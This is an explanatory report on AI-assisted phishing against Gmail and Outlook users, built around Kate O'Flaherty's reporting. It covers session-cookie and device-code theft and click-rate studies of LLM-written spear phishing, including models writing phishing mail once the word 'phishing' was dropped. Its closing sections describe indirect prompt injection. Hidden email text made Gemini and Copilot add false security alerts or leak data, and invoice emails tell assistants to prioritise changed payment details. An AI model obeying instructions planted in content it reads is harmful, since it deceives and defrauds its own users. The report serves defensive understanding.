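# Kate O'Flaherty's reporting on AI-powered phishing and attacks on Gmail users

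## Who is Kate O'Flaherty, and what has she written about email attacks?

Kate O'Flaherty is a freelance journalist who covers cybersecurity and privacy. According to *Kate O'Flaherty*, her author page at the IT trade site ITPro, she has covered the subject for well over a decade and has written for Forbes, Wired, the Guardian, the Observer, the Times and Infosecurity Magazine. TechTarget's *Kate O'Flaherty* also lists the Economist. Much of her work covers broader subjects, such as cyber warfare and the security of critical infrastructure, but she has written regularly about email attacks since at least 2020.

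Most of these attacks are phishing, in which a message or call impersonates someone trusted in order to obtain credentials, money or access. The aim is often account takeover, which means gaining control of another person's account, commonly by stealing a password, a login code or a session cookie (the small file that keeps a browser signed in). An email account is especially useful to steal because many other services send password resets there. Since AI chatbots came into wide use in 2023, news outlets have published many warnings that AI is making these attacks worse, often addressed to users of Gmail, Google's email service, and Outlook, Microsoft's. Some of the most widely repeated warnings came from Forbes.

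### Second factors and stolen sessions

In *A Password-Less Future*, a September 2020 feature for Infosecurity Magazine, O'Flaherty asked whether companies could give up passwords. The usual protection against a stolen password was then two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof, such as a code or a device, besides the password. (She generally writes "multi-factor authentication" or MFA, which can involve more than two proofs.) Andrew Shikiar of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that wants to reduce reliance on passwords, pointed to a weakness in this method. An attacker who gets between the victim and the real site can relay a one-time code while it is still valid, whether the code came by text message or from an authenticator app. The feature ended by recommending multi-factor login with biometrics and security keys, which are small hardware devices that prove who is signing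 in, though people do lose them. Some of the forecasts in the feature are now out of date. For example, Alex Schlager of Verizon Business thought passwords could disappear within three to four years.

In 2022 she reported on a large real case of the problem Shikiar described, a phishing campaign that got past multi-factor login. Infosecurity Magazine published her story on 13 July, and it was based on Microsoft's *From cookie theft to BEC* (2022), published the day before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Kate O'Flaherty* lists the story as one of six news stories for that month.

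The attack began with an email, which in one version told the recipient about a voicemail and had an HTML file attached. The victim ended up at a login page that was really a proxy, a server that relayed everything between the victim and the genuine site. After the victim entered the password and the second proof of identity that the genuine site required, the site issued a session cookie, and the proxy kept a copy. The cookie let the attacker sign in without another code. Microsoft calls this adversary-in-the-middle phishing. The attackers then read their victims' mail and used the mailboxes for payment fraud against other people.

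The report's figure of more than 10,000 organisations counts those the campaign targeted, not those it breached. Some login methods do resist the attack, although O'Flaherty quoted Microsoft as saying that the attacker gets in "regardless of the sign-in method". Sean Wright, an independent researcher she quoted a few paragraphs later, recommended FIDO-based security tokens because of their record against phishing. Such a token responds only to the genuine site, so a login through a proxy fails and leaves no cookie to steal. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes the same technique in a campaign of that year and limits the danger to multi-factor login that is not phishing-resistant.

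### Generative AI and the false invoice

ITPro published O'Flaherty's first long treatment of AI in this field, *Six generative AI cyber security threats and how to mitigate them*, on 19 June 2023, early in the chatbot boom. The feature sorts threats by what a model produces (text, video, audio, images or code) and adds a sixth category for combinations. Her interviewees expected text to matter most in the near term because text models were the most mature. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a security company, thought AI could let attackers use spear phishing, which is tailored to a particular target, on large numbers of people at once. Adam Blake of ThreatSpike Labs imagined a convincing email backed up by a fake video and audio clip.

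The feature's discussion of phishing is about what "could" happen, and it includes no case of a criminal who had used a chatbot to write a phishing message. That was reasonable enough in mid-2023, but it means the feature records what experts feared rather than what had happened. The advice was conventional. Maher Yamout of Kaspersky recommended multi-factor authentication, and Sherrets recommended staff training.

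O'Flaherty's ITPro feature *What is business email compromise (BEC)?* does include cases. It is undated, but it cites a 2023 report, and ITPro's list of her articles places it after the one on generative AI. Business email compromise is a kind of phishing in which the attacker poses as a company's chief executive, supplier or customer to get money from the company. Adam Pilton, a former detective on the cybercrime team at Dorset Police, described a small manufacturer that received an invoice for about £4,000. The invoice looked just like the hundreds the company had received from the same supplier, except that the bank details were a criminal's. David Warshavski of the security firm Sygnia described an attack that used AI. Someone cloned a chief executive's voice with a publicly available tool and sent an audio message to the finance chief, who found it odd and contacted the real chief executive.

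The AI attack failed, and the invoice fraud, as Pilton told it, involved no AI. Two anecdotes prove little about how often either kind of attack happens, but they fit what Joe Stewart of eSentire said in the same article, that simple manipulation of emails is often enough. According to Matt Cooke of Proofpoint, these messages are hard to filter because they contain no malware or malicious links for a scanner to find.

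O'Flaherty's sources disagreed on whether software can recognise AI-made attacks. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, said in the June 2023 feature that no known tool could do it. Alex Hinchliffe of Palo Alto Networks said in the later feature that such tools exist. His claim is hard to assess because he works for a company that sells security products, and the article doesn't name a tool or give a detection rate. Many of the people O'Flaherty quotes work for firms with something to sell, so much of this coverage calls for the same caution.

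O'Flaherty (2024) returned to the subject in *Business Email Compromise*, published on the website Assured on 5 March 2024. NetDiligence counted 1,480 insurance claims for this kind of fraud between 2018 and 2022, 71% of them in the last two years. Verizon put the median theft at $50,000. The article describes four forms of the fraud, and the differences between them matter for defence. In one, the attacker takes over a real mailbox inside the company and reads the threads for material. A second login factor (MFA) may well stop that. In another, the attacker sends a false bill in a supplier's name, which involves no login on the victim's side. James Todd of the security company Adarma recommended MFA but conceded that it would not prevent every form of the fraud.

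The article advises checking payments through a separate channel. It cites an FBI finding that fraudsters spoof business phone numbers to "confirm" false bank details, and suggests a video call before large transfers. But it also quotes Curran on AI-generated fake video, which could make a video call unreliable too. Calling a number already on file, as Hinchliffe had recommended at ITPro, is harder to subvert because the company chooses whom to call.

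### Passkeys, from "wait" to "adopt"

The login method that defeats the 2022 proxy attack no longer requires a separate piece of hardware. It is now available as a passkey, a cryptographic credential that works only on the genuine site and that nobody can type into a fake one. O'Flaherty explains the mechanism in ITPro's *What do passkeys mean for your business?*, written some time after Google made passkeys the default for personal accounts in October 2023. When a user registers, the device generates a pair of keys, sends the public key to the service and keeps the private one. At each login, the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. The device then uses the private key to prove itself, and the service checks the proof against the public key. Nothing secret crosses the network. As David Emm of Kaspersky put it, "there's nothing for the phishers to capture".

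The article nonetheless told many firms to hold off and try passkeys privately first. Emm pointed to a directory that then listed just over 70 sites supporting them, and Mark Taylor of the IT company Chorus said that Entra ID, the Microsoft system many employers use for staff logins, did not yet make passkeys easy. Pedro Martinez of Thales also worried that banks or hospitals might see copying passkeys between a user's devices as a risk.

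That advice is out of date. Luiz Simpson of the security firm Bridewell recommends passkeys in ITPro's 2026 feature *Multi-channel phishing attacks*, and notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now prefers them to passwords and MFA.

The same feature also covers attacks that passkeys don't prevent. Simpson describes cases in which a user already signed in to a Microsoft or Google workspace approves a malicious app, giving it access to data. Because the login is genuine, a more secure login would not help. Phishing has also spread beyond email, which O'Flaherty covered in ITPro's *Phishing tactics* around late 2024. The training company KnowBe4 later reported a 41% rise in attacks through Microsoft Teams between October 2025 and March 2026. Claims about AI have become more definite since 2023. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, says that AI can write a personalised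 message in seconds and that some lures now adapt to the victim's replies, but he gives no measurements. He concludes that some people will always be fooled, so a company should limit what an attacker can reach afterwards, whereas the older pieces consistently treat training as an effective defence.

A still later ITPro feature, *Zero-click email attacks*, describes a campaign in which victims only had to open a message. The Russian state-backed group Laundry Bear exploited a flaw in Zimbra, a business email system, to attack Ukrainian government bodies and American defence and nuclear targets. It stole 90 days of email, along with session tokens and saved credentials. The group then moved on to Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Outlook for organisations, where its access could survive a password reset. The article says the campaign "likely used AI" but doesn't explain where. It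 adds that there is no need to panic, because the attacks were narrowly targeted and depended on unpatched software.

### Whose Gmail warning?

Her Forbes articles on Gmail were not available for this report, so it is unclear which of the magazine's Gmail warnings she wrote, what evidence she used and what she advised.

Several Forbes writers publish warnings of this sort, so the subject alone doesn't show who wrote one. The web address of a warning to Gmail, Outlook and Apple Mail users, dated 3 January 2025, places it in Zak Doffman's column. Other outlets that pick up such stories tend to credit only "Forbes", so their readers can't tell who did the reporting. These retellings can also change the substance of the story.

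For example, at the end of that month, a caller posing as Google support tried to talk Zach Latta, the founder of the coding charity Hack Club, into giving up his account, but he grew suspicious and stopped in time. *Incident 942* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists eight reports of the episode. The technology site The Register kept its headline factual, writing that Google was taking action after a coder reported the most sophisticated attack he had seen. Forbes's headline on 30 January was "Gmail Security Warning For 2.5 Billion Users—AI Hack Confirmed". That figure is Gmail's entire user base, while the incident was one failed attempt on one man.

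Other outlets retold the Forbes story. The New York Post's *Gmail warns users to secure accounts after ‘malicious’ AI hack confirmed* (2025) cited Forbes without naming the writer, and opened with scams that threatened "the security of billions of Gmail users". Its headline attributes the warning to Gmail, but in the story the warning comes from Forbes, and a Google spokesperson only describes an optional security setting. The Post did report that Latta had stopped the scam, and it described similar attempts on the investor Garry Tan and the consultant Sam Mitrovic. The news site Edexlive, also citing Forbes, wrote that Latta "fell victim". Another site, Dataconomy, attributed the warning to the FBI in its headline.

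By September 2025, more stories were claiming that Google had warned all Gmail users about a major security problem. Google (2025) called these stories "entirely false".

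## How has AI changed phishing and account theft aimed at Gmail and Outlook users?

AI has made it much cheaper to write a phishing message that suits its recipient. The evidence for larger changes is weaker, partly because warnings to Gmail and Outlook users tend to merge three uses of AI. Criminals can have a language model research a target and write a personal message. They can use a synthetic voice on a phone call. Or they can leave a whole campaign to software that finds targets, sends the messages and reacts to the results. A criminal can do any of these without the others, and most of the good measurements concern written messages. (Hiding instructions in an email to mislead the recipient's own AI assistant is a different kind of attack.)

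### Two calls from "Google"

The two best-known "AI" attacks on Gmail users were phone calls, and both failed. In 2024 Sam Mitrovic, an IT consultant, received a notification asking him to approve an attempt to recover his Gmail account. beSpacific's *Gmail Account Takeover* reproduces the start of his description of what happened. He denied the request, which came from the United States, and about 40 minutes later missed a call from "Google Sydney". A week later, he received another recovery request at almost the same time of day.

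This time he spoke to the caller, who agreed to send him an email. According to PhoneArena's *Watch out for this Gmail scam that could easily fool you*, Mitrovic could hear typing and call-centre noise in the background. The email appeared to come from a Google address, which the scammers had faked using Salesforce, a customer-management system. But it listed a recipient at "InternalCaseTracking", a domain that doesn't belong to Google, and Mitrovic hung up.

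The danger for Mitrovic was in approving the recovery request, because Google takes approval as confirmation that the person asking to get back in is the owner. He would not have lost his account just by talking to the caller or opening the email. Tech.co's *How to Protect Yourself From New Gmail AI Hack* reports that he later learned from Reddit that the caller would next have asked him to authenticate his account's security details. Which?'s *Google impersonation scam targets Gmail and Google Pay users* describes a variant in which the scammer requests an account reset and persuades the victim to read out the security code that Google sends.

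The claim that the caller was an AI rests on Mitrovic's judgement of the voice. He may well have been right, but the other warning signs don't show whether the caller was an AI. For example, United Nations University's *Staying Safe from AI Driven Gmail Scams* says he was suspicious partly because real tech support doesn't call unexpectedly, but an unexpected call from a human would be just as suspicious.

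Zach Latta's case, in January 2025, is better documented. He published a step-by-step account on GitHub (zachlatta, 2025), along with a recording of the call's last seven minutes. A woman calling herself Chloe said she worked for Google Workspace, Google's service for organisations, and that someone had got into his account from Frankfurt. The caller ID showed "Google", and the number appeared on Google's help pages. When Latta asked for proof by email, she sent a message from a subdomain of g.co, a genuine Google domain. The message passed the checks that normally expose a forged sender. Members of his charity, Hack Club, later concluded that a bug in Workspace almost certainly made this possible. The bug seemed to let anyone create a workspace under a g.co subdomain and send some emails from it without proving they owned it.

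Latta searched his login records and found no login from Frankfurt. The call dropped, and "Solomon", supposedly Chloe's manager, called back. Solomon said that Latta couldn't call the number back, although Chloe had said he could. He then asked Latta to open Gmail on his phone and tap the number 84, claiming this would sign out the intruder.

That tap would have lost him the account. Google's prompt shows three numbers, and the user has to pick the one on the screen where someone is trying to get in. The check relies on the same person seeing both screens. The attacker had started the process, so he could see the 84 and read it out. A commenter under Latta's post pointed out that the matching number even makes the caller more believable.

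Latta wrote that two common precautions, checking the phone number and asking for an email from a genuine domain, would have led him to fall for the scam. He was right about the email, but he had only looked up the number without calling it, and a false caller ID can display a real number.

Latta never says in his account that either caller was an AI. He thought Chloe sounded like a real engineer, and a commenter who had spoken to Solomon a few weeks earlier was sure it was "the same guy". Scammers could also use the same synthetic voice twice, so this doesn't prove that the caller was human, but it is certainly not evidence of AI. AI may have had a smaller part, since Latta believed that the scammers had placed the call through Google Assistant, and another commenter suggested that they had misused its feature for phoning businesses. That would explain the caller ID but not the conversation,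 so the account gives little support to Forbes's "AI hack" headline.

Krebs on Security (2024), a cybersecurity news site, reported that the same trick worked on a man named Tony, who pressed "Yes, it's me" on the Google prompt. A second caller, posing as a maker of cryptocurrency hardware, then forwarded him a message sent from his own Gmail account that contained his Social Security number and other personal details. This convinced Tony that he was in danger, and he typed the recovery phrase for his cryptocurrency into a phishing site.

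### How many people click on AI-written phishing?

The most repeated figure, a 54% click rate, comes from an experiment with 101 people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited participants through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work, and expected "targeted marketing emails". A tool built on GPT-4o then searched the web for information about each person in the AI groups, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used that information to write an email.

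The team divided the participants at random into four groups. An adapted spam email got 12% of its recipients to click. An email by human experts and the fully automated AI emails each got 54%, and AI emails that a human could correct got 56%.

The AI matched the experts, but the two had different tasks. The experts wrote a single email about research jobs for everyone in their group, whereas the AI could mention each person's projects and interests. Each group also had only about 25 people, so 54% means 13 or 14 clicks, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. People who have just signed up for a university study may also be unusually open to an email about research. But only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity afterwards, so the rate among people who read their email may have been higher.

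The time and cost figures may matter more than the 54%. Researching a target and writing an email by hand took the team about 34 minutes, while the automated version cost about four cents. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but usually complied when asked for an "email".

A much larger field test found lower click rates, and a human's personalised emails clearly outperformed the AI's. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university. About 10% of people who received personalised AI emails clicked, compared with about 4% for generic emails, whether a person or an AI had written them. A security researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails, using the same kind of public information and spending seven minutes on each, and about 24% of the recipients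 clicked.

The lower rates are partly due to the setting, since the university had told its staff to expect a phishing exercise and the attackers' models were small ones that ran on local hardware. The comparison between personalised and generic emails is also uneven, because personalised emails went only to people with information about them online, while most of the generic ones went to people without any. When the team sent generic emails to people with an online profile, 3.3% to 7.6% clicked, depending on the group. Personalisation still seems to help, but perhaps by less than the headline claim that it "almost triples" the click rate. More information didn't make the AI's emails more effective, as the people with the longest profiles were the least likely to click.

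Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has compared AI with its own red team (security staff who imitate attackers) since 2023. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) gives these click rates:

| Round | AI | Human red team |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% |

Hoxhunt describes this as a 55% improvement in AI's performance relative to humans, from 31% worse to 24% better. But the AI's click rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023, while the rate for human-written emails fell by almost half. In 2023 ChatGPT 3.5 answered a single prompt, whereas in each later round an AI agent with access to details such as the recipient's role and country sent 70,000 emails. Hoxhunt warns against comparing the 2023 rates directly with the later ones. Some of the agent's emails were also improved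 versions of human-written attacks, so the later rounds don't fully separate AI from human work.

The 2025 lead amounts to about five extra clicks per thousand emails. Hoxhunt argues that the relative difference is more informative than the absolute rates. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) quotes this argument alongside the full figures. The argument is reasonable for a criminal who sends millions of emails, but the absolute rates are more useful to someone wondering how likely they are to be fooled. Hoxhunt also has an interest in the result because it sells the agent as part of its training.

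The same report estimates that AI wrote only 0.7% to 4.7% of the phishing emails that got past filters in 2024, but Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* reports a later increase. The models in all three tests are well behind those of late 2026, so the results probably understate how well AI can now write a phishing email.

### From a click to a stolen account

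None of these tests measured account theft. In the university experiments, a click led to a survey or a page about phishing, and Hoxhunt counted a click as a failure. A real thief usually also needs the victim to type in a password, pass on a code or approve a prompt. Some people who click would notice the fake page and leave, and a passkey would stop a fake login page from working.

A phishing email also has to reach the inbox, and Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Heiding's team rewrote its spam email until the email programs it tested accepted it, and the German university set its spam filter to let the simulated attacks through. These choices make sense for studying human behaviour, but they remove a defence that real attackers face.

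It is uncertain how well filtering protects against personalised AI emails. The university's commercial filter flagged one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik's team ran through it. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, the journal version of the 54% study, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails when asked how suspicious each one was. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter for a real inbox would need a far larger test, because even a low rate of false alarms would hide a lot of wanted mail.

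The click rates also leave out phishing calls. Mitrovic guessed, without data, that a fairly high share of people who answered such a call would fall for it, according to AppleInsider's *Scammers use AI to create scarily convincing phishing calls*.

### Approving an attacker's device in Outlook

Some of the most effective recent attacks on Outlook users depend on a genuine Microsoft login and work without AI. Forg365 is a phishing service that targets Microsoft 365, the subscription many employers use to provide Outlook. Suped's *Forg365 phishing platform targets Microsoft 365 with device code attacks* (2026) summarises research that the security firm ZeroBEC published on 9 July 2026. The operators sell the service on Telegram for $400 a month, according to Paubox's *Forg365 phishing tool keeps stolen Microsoft accounts open indefinitely*. One of Forg365's two methods is the proxy attack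 that O'Flaherty reported on in 2022. The other exploits a login method meant for devices such as televisions, where it is awkward to type a password.

Normally, the television shows a short code, the user signs in on a phone or laptop and enters it, and Microsoft gives the television access. In the attack, the criminal's software requests the code. An email about a business document leads the victim to a page that looks like a Microsoft verification screen and displays the code. The victim enters it on Microsoft's real site, gives the correct password and completes the second login step. Microsoft then sends an access token, which works much like a session cookie, to the criminal's device because that device requested the code.

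The password check works properly, but it doesn't show whether the person signing in meant to give access to someone else's device. *The New Hotness in Phishing* (Taiwo and Dubree, 2026) explains that the second-factor prompts are also genuine, and that the attack often gets past an employer's extra rules about who may sign in and from where. A passkey wouldn't help either, because the victim is on Microsoft's real site. The criminal never learns the password, but a browser add-on that comes with Forg365 keeps renewing the stolen access.

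Forg365 has competitors. Cisco Talos' *ARToken inside an EvilTokens affiliate panel targeting Microsoft 365* describes a control panel with tools for reading a victim's email, committing payment fraud and copying files. The panel is highly automated, but ordinary software can do all of this without AI.

The FBI has warned about another such service, Kali365, which appeared in April 2026. VPNCentral's *FBI warns Kali365 phishing service is hijacking Microsoft 365 access tokens* reports that, according to the warning, attackers can capture access tokens without directly stealing a password or login code. The harmful step is entering a code that someone else supplied. Latta's attacker similarly wanted him to tap a real Google prompt during a phone call. Never approving a login, recovery or device that you didn't start yourself is a more practical rule than "do not click on anything", which people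 who use email for work can't follow. Employers can also block device-code logins for staff who don't need them.

### Google's November 2026 report

Google's regular reports on how attackers use AI show a shift towards automation during 2026. In February, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains for attackers, with AI helping them research targets, deceive people and develop malware. The 16 November edition is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", and Google titled its short summary *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

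The main example in Google's accompanying statement has little to do with phishing. Mancini (2026), in The Hill, quotes Google as saying that attackers now use autonomous AI systems to study software updates, work out which flaw an update fixes and build an attack on that flaw, with no human involvement. Google's overall assessment is a little more cautious, placing the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack but at least one human operator is still involved. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that the attacks exploit unfixed problems with greater speed and scale but don't use groundbreaking methods. Google also used the announcement to promote its own AI security product.

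The most direct consequence for Gmail and Outlook users is that updates have become more urgent. Attackers can learn about a flaw from the update that fixes it, then target anyone who hasn't installed it. If AI can build the attack quickly, users have less time to install the update before they are at risk. Google maintains Gmail's servers, but users have to update their own browsers and phones, and organisations that run their own mail servers have to update those too, as the Zimbra attacks showed.

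## How can a hidden instruction in an email turn an AI summary into a scam?

An AI assistant has to read an email to summarise it, and the sender decides what the email contains. If the email includes an instruction to the assistant, the assistant may follow it, for example by adding a false security warning to the summary. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that an AI system will read, rather than typing them into the system. Kai Greshake and colleagues named the attack in their 2023 paper *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on systems including Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

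The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the email as a single stream of text. When someone asks Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to summarise a message, that stream contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the email itself. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) explains that many applications combine instructions and outside material in this way, with no reliable way to keep them apart. A developer can label the email as data, but the model still has to infer from the text what to act on, and an attacker can write text that looks like a command.

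Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which a website runs text typed into a form as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no equivalent. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) accepts that prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

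### A false password alert from Gemini

The best-known demonstration on Gmail dates from July 2025. An unnamed researcher submitted it to 0din, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems. Marco Figueroa, who manages the programme, published it in *Phishing For Gemini* (2025).

An email usually contains code that controls how its words look. The researcher set part of the text to size zero and coloured it white, so the recipient saw only blank space. Gemini worked from the underlying code, which still contained the hidden words. In them, the researcher instructed Gemini to end its summary with a warning that the reader's Gmail password had been compromised, along with a phone number to call. The researcher also made the instruction look as if it came from an administrator, which Figueroa says led Gemini to give it priority. When the recipient asked for a summary,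 Gemini wrote one and added the warning.

In a real attack, the number would belong to a scammer, who could ask the caller for a password or a login code. The conversation might resemble the fake Google calls to Sam Mitrovic and Zach Latta, but the victim would make the call, so no unexpected call would arouse suspicion.

Many email defences check where a link leads or what an attachment does, and this email had neither. TechRepublic's *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini’s Email Summaries* notes that a message without attachments is less likely to alarm a user or trigger a spam filter. A scanner can still find the instruction in the message's code, and Figueroa recommends isolating emails that contain text styled to be invisible. His claim that filters find "only harmless prose" is therefore true only of filters that ignore hidden text.

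That would not stop every version of the attack, because the instruction doesn't have to be invisible. Dennis Xu, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, suggested in IT Brew's *In summary* that an attacker could put a visible command in a 20-page email, or use grey text instead of white. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a later attack that relied on an invented conversation.

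The reader may trust the warning because it appears in Google's own summary, while the email looks harmless. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) quotes the software developer Apollo Raines, who says that people have learned to distrust email but not their AI assistant. This is plausible, but Figueroa reports no test of how many people would believe the warning or call the number. He advises companies to teach staff that a summary is not an authoritative security alert, which is sound advice because a summary of a stranger's email is no evidence that anything has happened to the reader's account.

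The proof of concept showed that Gemini could repeat an attacker's warning as part of a summary, but Figueroa gives no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the trick worked. He rated the social impact as moderate because an attacker could send the email in bulk but still needed each victim to request a summary and then call the number. Google spokesperson Ross Richendrfer told IT Brew that he had not yet seen active attacks using such tactics, and Xu said the same.

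Kev Breen of the security company Immersive tried the trick on 15 July, five days after Figueroa's post. Gemini still included the false alert, but its answer began by mentioning "a hidden warning in the signature", which would probably have made a careful reader suspicious.

Some coverage made the risk sound much larger. Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025) opened with the claim that the flaw could put Gmail's 2 billion users at risk. That figure, like the one in Forbes's headline about Latta, is Gmail's user base. Someone who never asked Gemini for a summary would have seen an ordinary email.

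### Copilot in Outlook and Teams

Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, had a similar weakness. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published by the security company Permiso in March 2026, describes tests of three ways to summarise an email: the "Summarize" button above the message in Outlook, the chat pane beside the message in Outlook, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace messaging app.

When Permiso put an obvious instruction in a short email, Copilot detected it and refused to summarize the email. Permiso then put the instruction in a longer, more natural email. The Outlook button sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the attacker's text. The chat pane was usually more cautious, though it followed hidden instructions in some email programs. Teams was the most likely to add the attacker's text to the end of a normal summary.

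The differences matter because a user who gets a refusal in Outlook may try Teams. But Permiso doesn't say how many times it ran each test, so its results don't give a failure rate for any of the three.

Permiso's version of the false alert warned of a sign-in from an unrecognised device and included a link for securing the account. A link suits a scammer better than a phone number because it can take the victim straight to a fake login page. In *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, Andi Ahmeti, who found the flaw, told Underhill (2026) that the most interesting result was how much more convincing the text became inside Copilot's window. That was his own judgement, since Permiso doesn't report showing the alerts to ordinary users.

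Copilot can also search beyond the email, including Teams conversations and stored files, depending on the user's permissions. In one of Permiso's tests, the hidden instruction got Copilot to look up recent Teams messages and put material from them into the attacker's link. Anyone who clicked the link could have unknowingly sent that material to the attacker. Permiso warns that this would not always work, because it depends on what Copilot can retrieve and on a company's other security controls.

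Microsoft reproduced the problem within a week of Permiso reporting it in January 2026 and finished rolling out fixes on 11 March, the day before Permiso published its findings. Underhill reports that the findings did not indicate widespread use by criminals.

Aim Security, an AI security startup, had already found a flaw in Copilot known as EchoLeak. According to Fortune (2025), an attacker could reach sensitive information from the apps and data connected to Copilot just by sending the user an email, even if the user never interacted with it. Fortune called this the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to achieve a goal. EchoLeak was in some ways more serious than the false alerts, because it could expose the data of even a user who distrusted every warning in a summary.

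The security company Varonis later found another route to the same data and called it SearchLeak. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the attacker hid the instruction in a web link instead of an email, and one click could expose messages, files and security codes from the victim's mailbox. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it.

### How common are hidden instructions on the web?

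The largest count of hidden instructions outside the laboratory covers webpages, not emails. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They checked the matches, partly by hand, because tutorials and news stories about the attack contain the same phrases. Fewer than half of the matches were real instructions to an AI system.

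That left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages. Another 3,312 came from two search engines for internet-connected devices, bringing the total to about 15,400. The archive figures work out to roughly one page in 124,000, though the paper calls the practice widespread. The true number could be higher, since a search for known phrases misses anything worded differently.

Most of these instructions were not scams. Site operators themselves had added about 80% of those in the archive, often to interfere with AI systems that copy or summarise their pages. The most common template was a request for random numbers. About 1,500 instructions were meant to manipulate reputations, for example by telling an assistant to treat a page as the authoritative source on its subject.

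Hidden instructions rarely worked when Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, but the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. The structure seems to help a model recognise that a sentence comes from a comment or some other part of the page that readers don't see. So an email assistant that converts messages to plain text should remove the hidden parts first, or a hidden instruction may look like an ordinary sentence.

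These rates don't measure how often a scam email would succeed. Many of the instructions were crude, and someone attacking a particular assistant can keep trying new ones until one works.

Google searched the same archive and reached a similar conclusion. It searched for known phrases, had Gemini classify the matches and had people check the results. Most were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to guide or deter AI systems. A small number tried to steal data, but Google did not find significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of cases, so it is hard to tell how much that increase matters.

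### Hidden text in real phishing emails

Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported that the security company's analysts had found malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails by mid-2025. But hidden text in a phishing email often has another purpose, as Microsoft discovered when it looked for attacks on AI assistants.

Microsoft (2026) searched customers' email for a set of invisible characters that can spell out a message to a language model. The first version of the search kept matching the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded those emojis, most of the remaining matches were harmless, and some came from security researchers testing the technique.

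Then, on 9 February 2026, the number of matches jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. A phishing campaign offering business loans caused the jump. In the messages Microsoft sampled, the senders had put hidden characters inside words such as "funding" so that a filter searching for the word would not find it. Those characters contained no instructions to an AI assistant, so a count of emails with hidden characters would have greatly exaggerated the number of attacks on assistants.

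Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime Security found other phishing emails that contained hidden text, apparently to make the emails seem harmless to security software that uses AI. One contained part of an Adidas newsletter and another a passage from a romance novel. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen unique cases in a week but had not seen the method work.

Sublime calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for emails that give an assistant orders. Most researchers would call those orders indirect too. In spring 2026, Bertiger and Wescott wrote that the kind of injection in the headlines made up less than 1% of what they saw, but they don't say exactly what they counted. They expected attacks on mailbox assistants to remain rare until more people used the assistants.

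Clearer examples had appeared by October. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes a Barracuda report on messages aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's assistant. One looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. It included a password-protected attachment, which is hard for a security scanner to inspect, and gave the password in the message. The email also contained a hidden instruction that could make an assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent, giving the attacker another chance if the recipient had ignored it.

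Another email in the report, an invoice, was closer to the Gemini demonstration. Its hidden text told the assistant to list changing a supplier's payment details as a "priority action" in its summary. An employee who followed the summary would have sent the next payment to the attacker. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no victim. Arntz points out that the hidden text may not reach the model, depending on how each assistant prepares the email.

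Sublime found a more ambitious attempt on 22 October. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target companies, usually wrote to the financial controller, and included a fake earlier conversation and a soon-to-expire discount. These tactics are typical of the invoice fraud Kate O'Flaherty has covered. The new part was an invisible instruction to forward the email and its invoice to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company.

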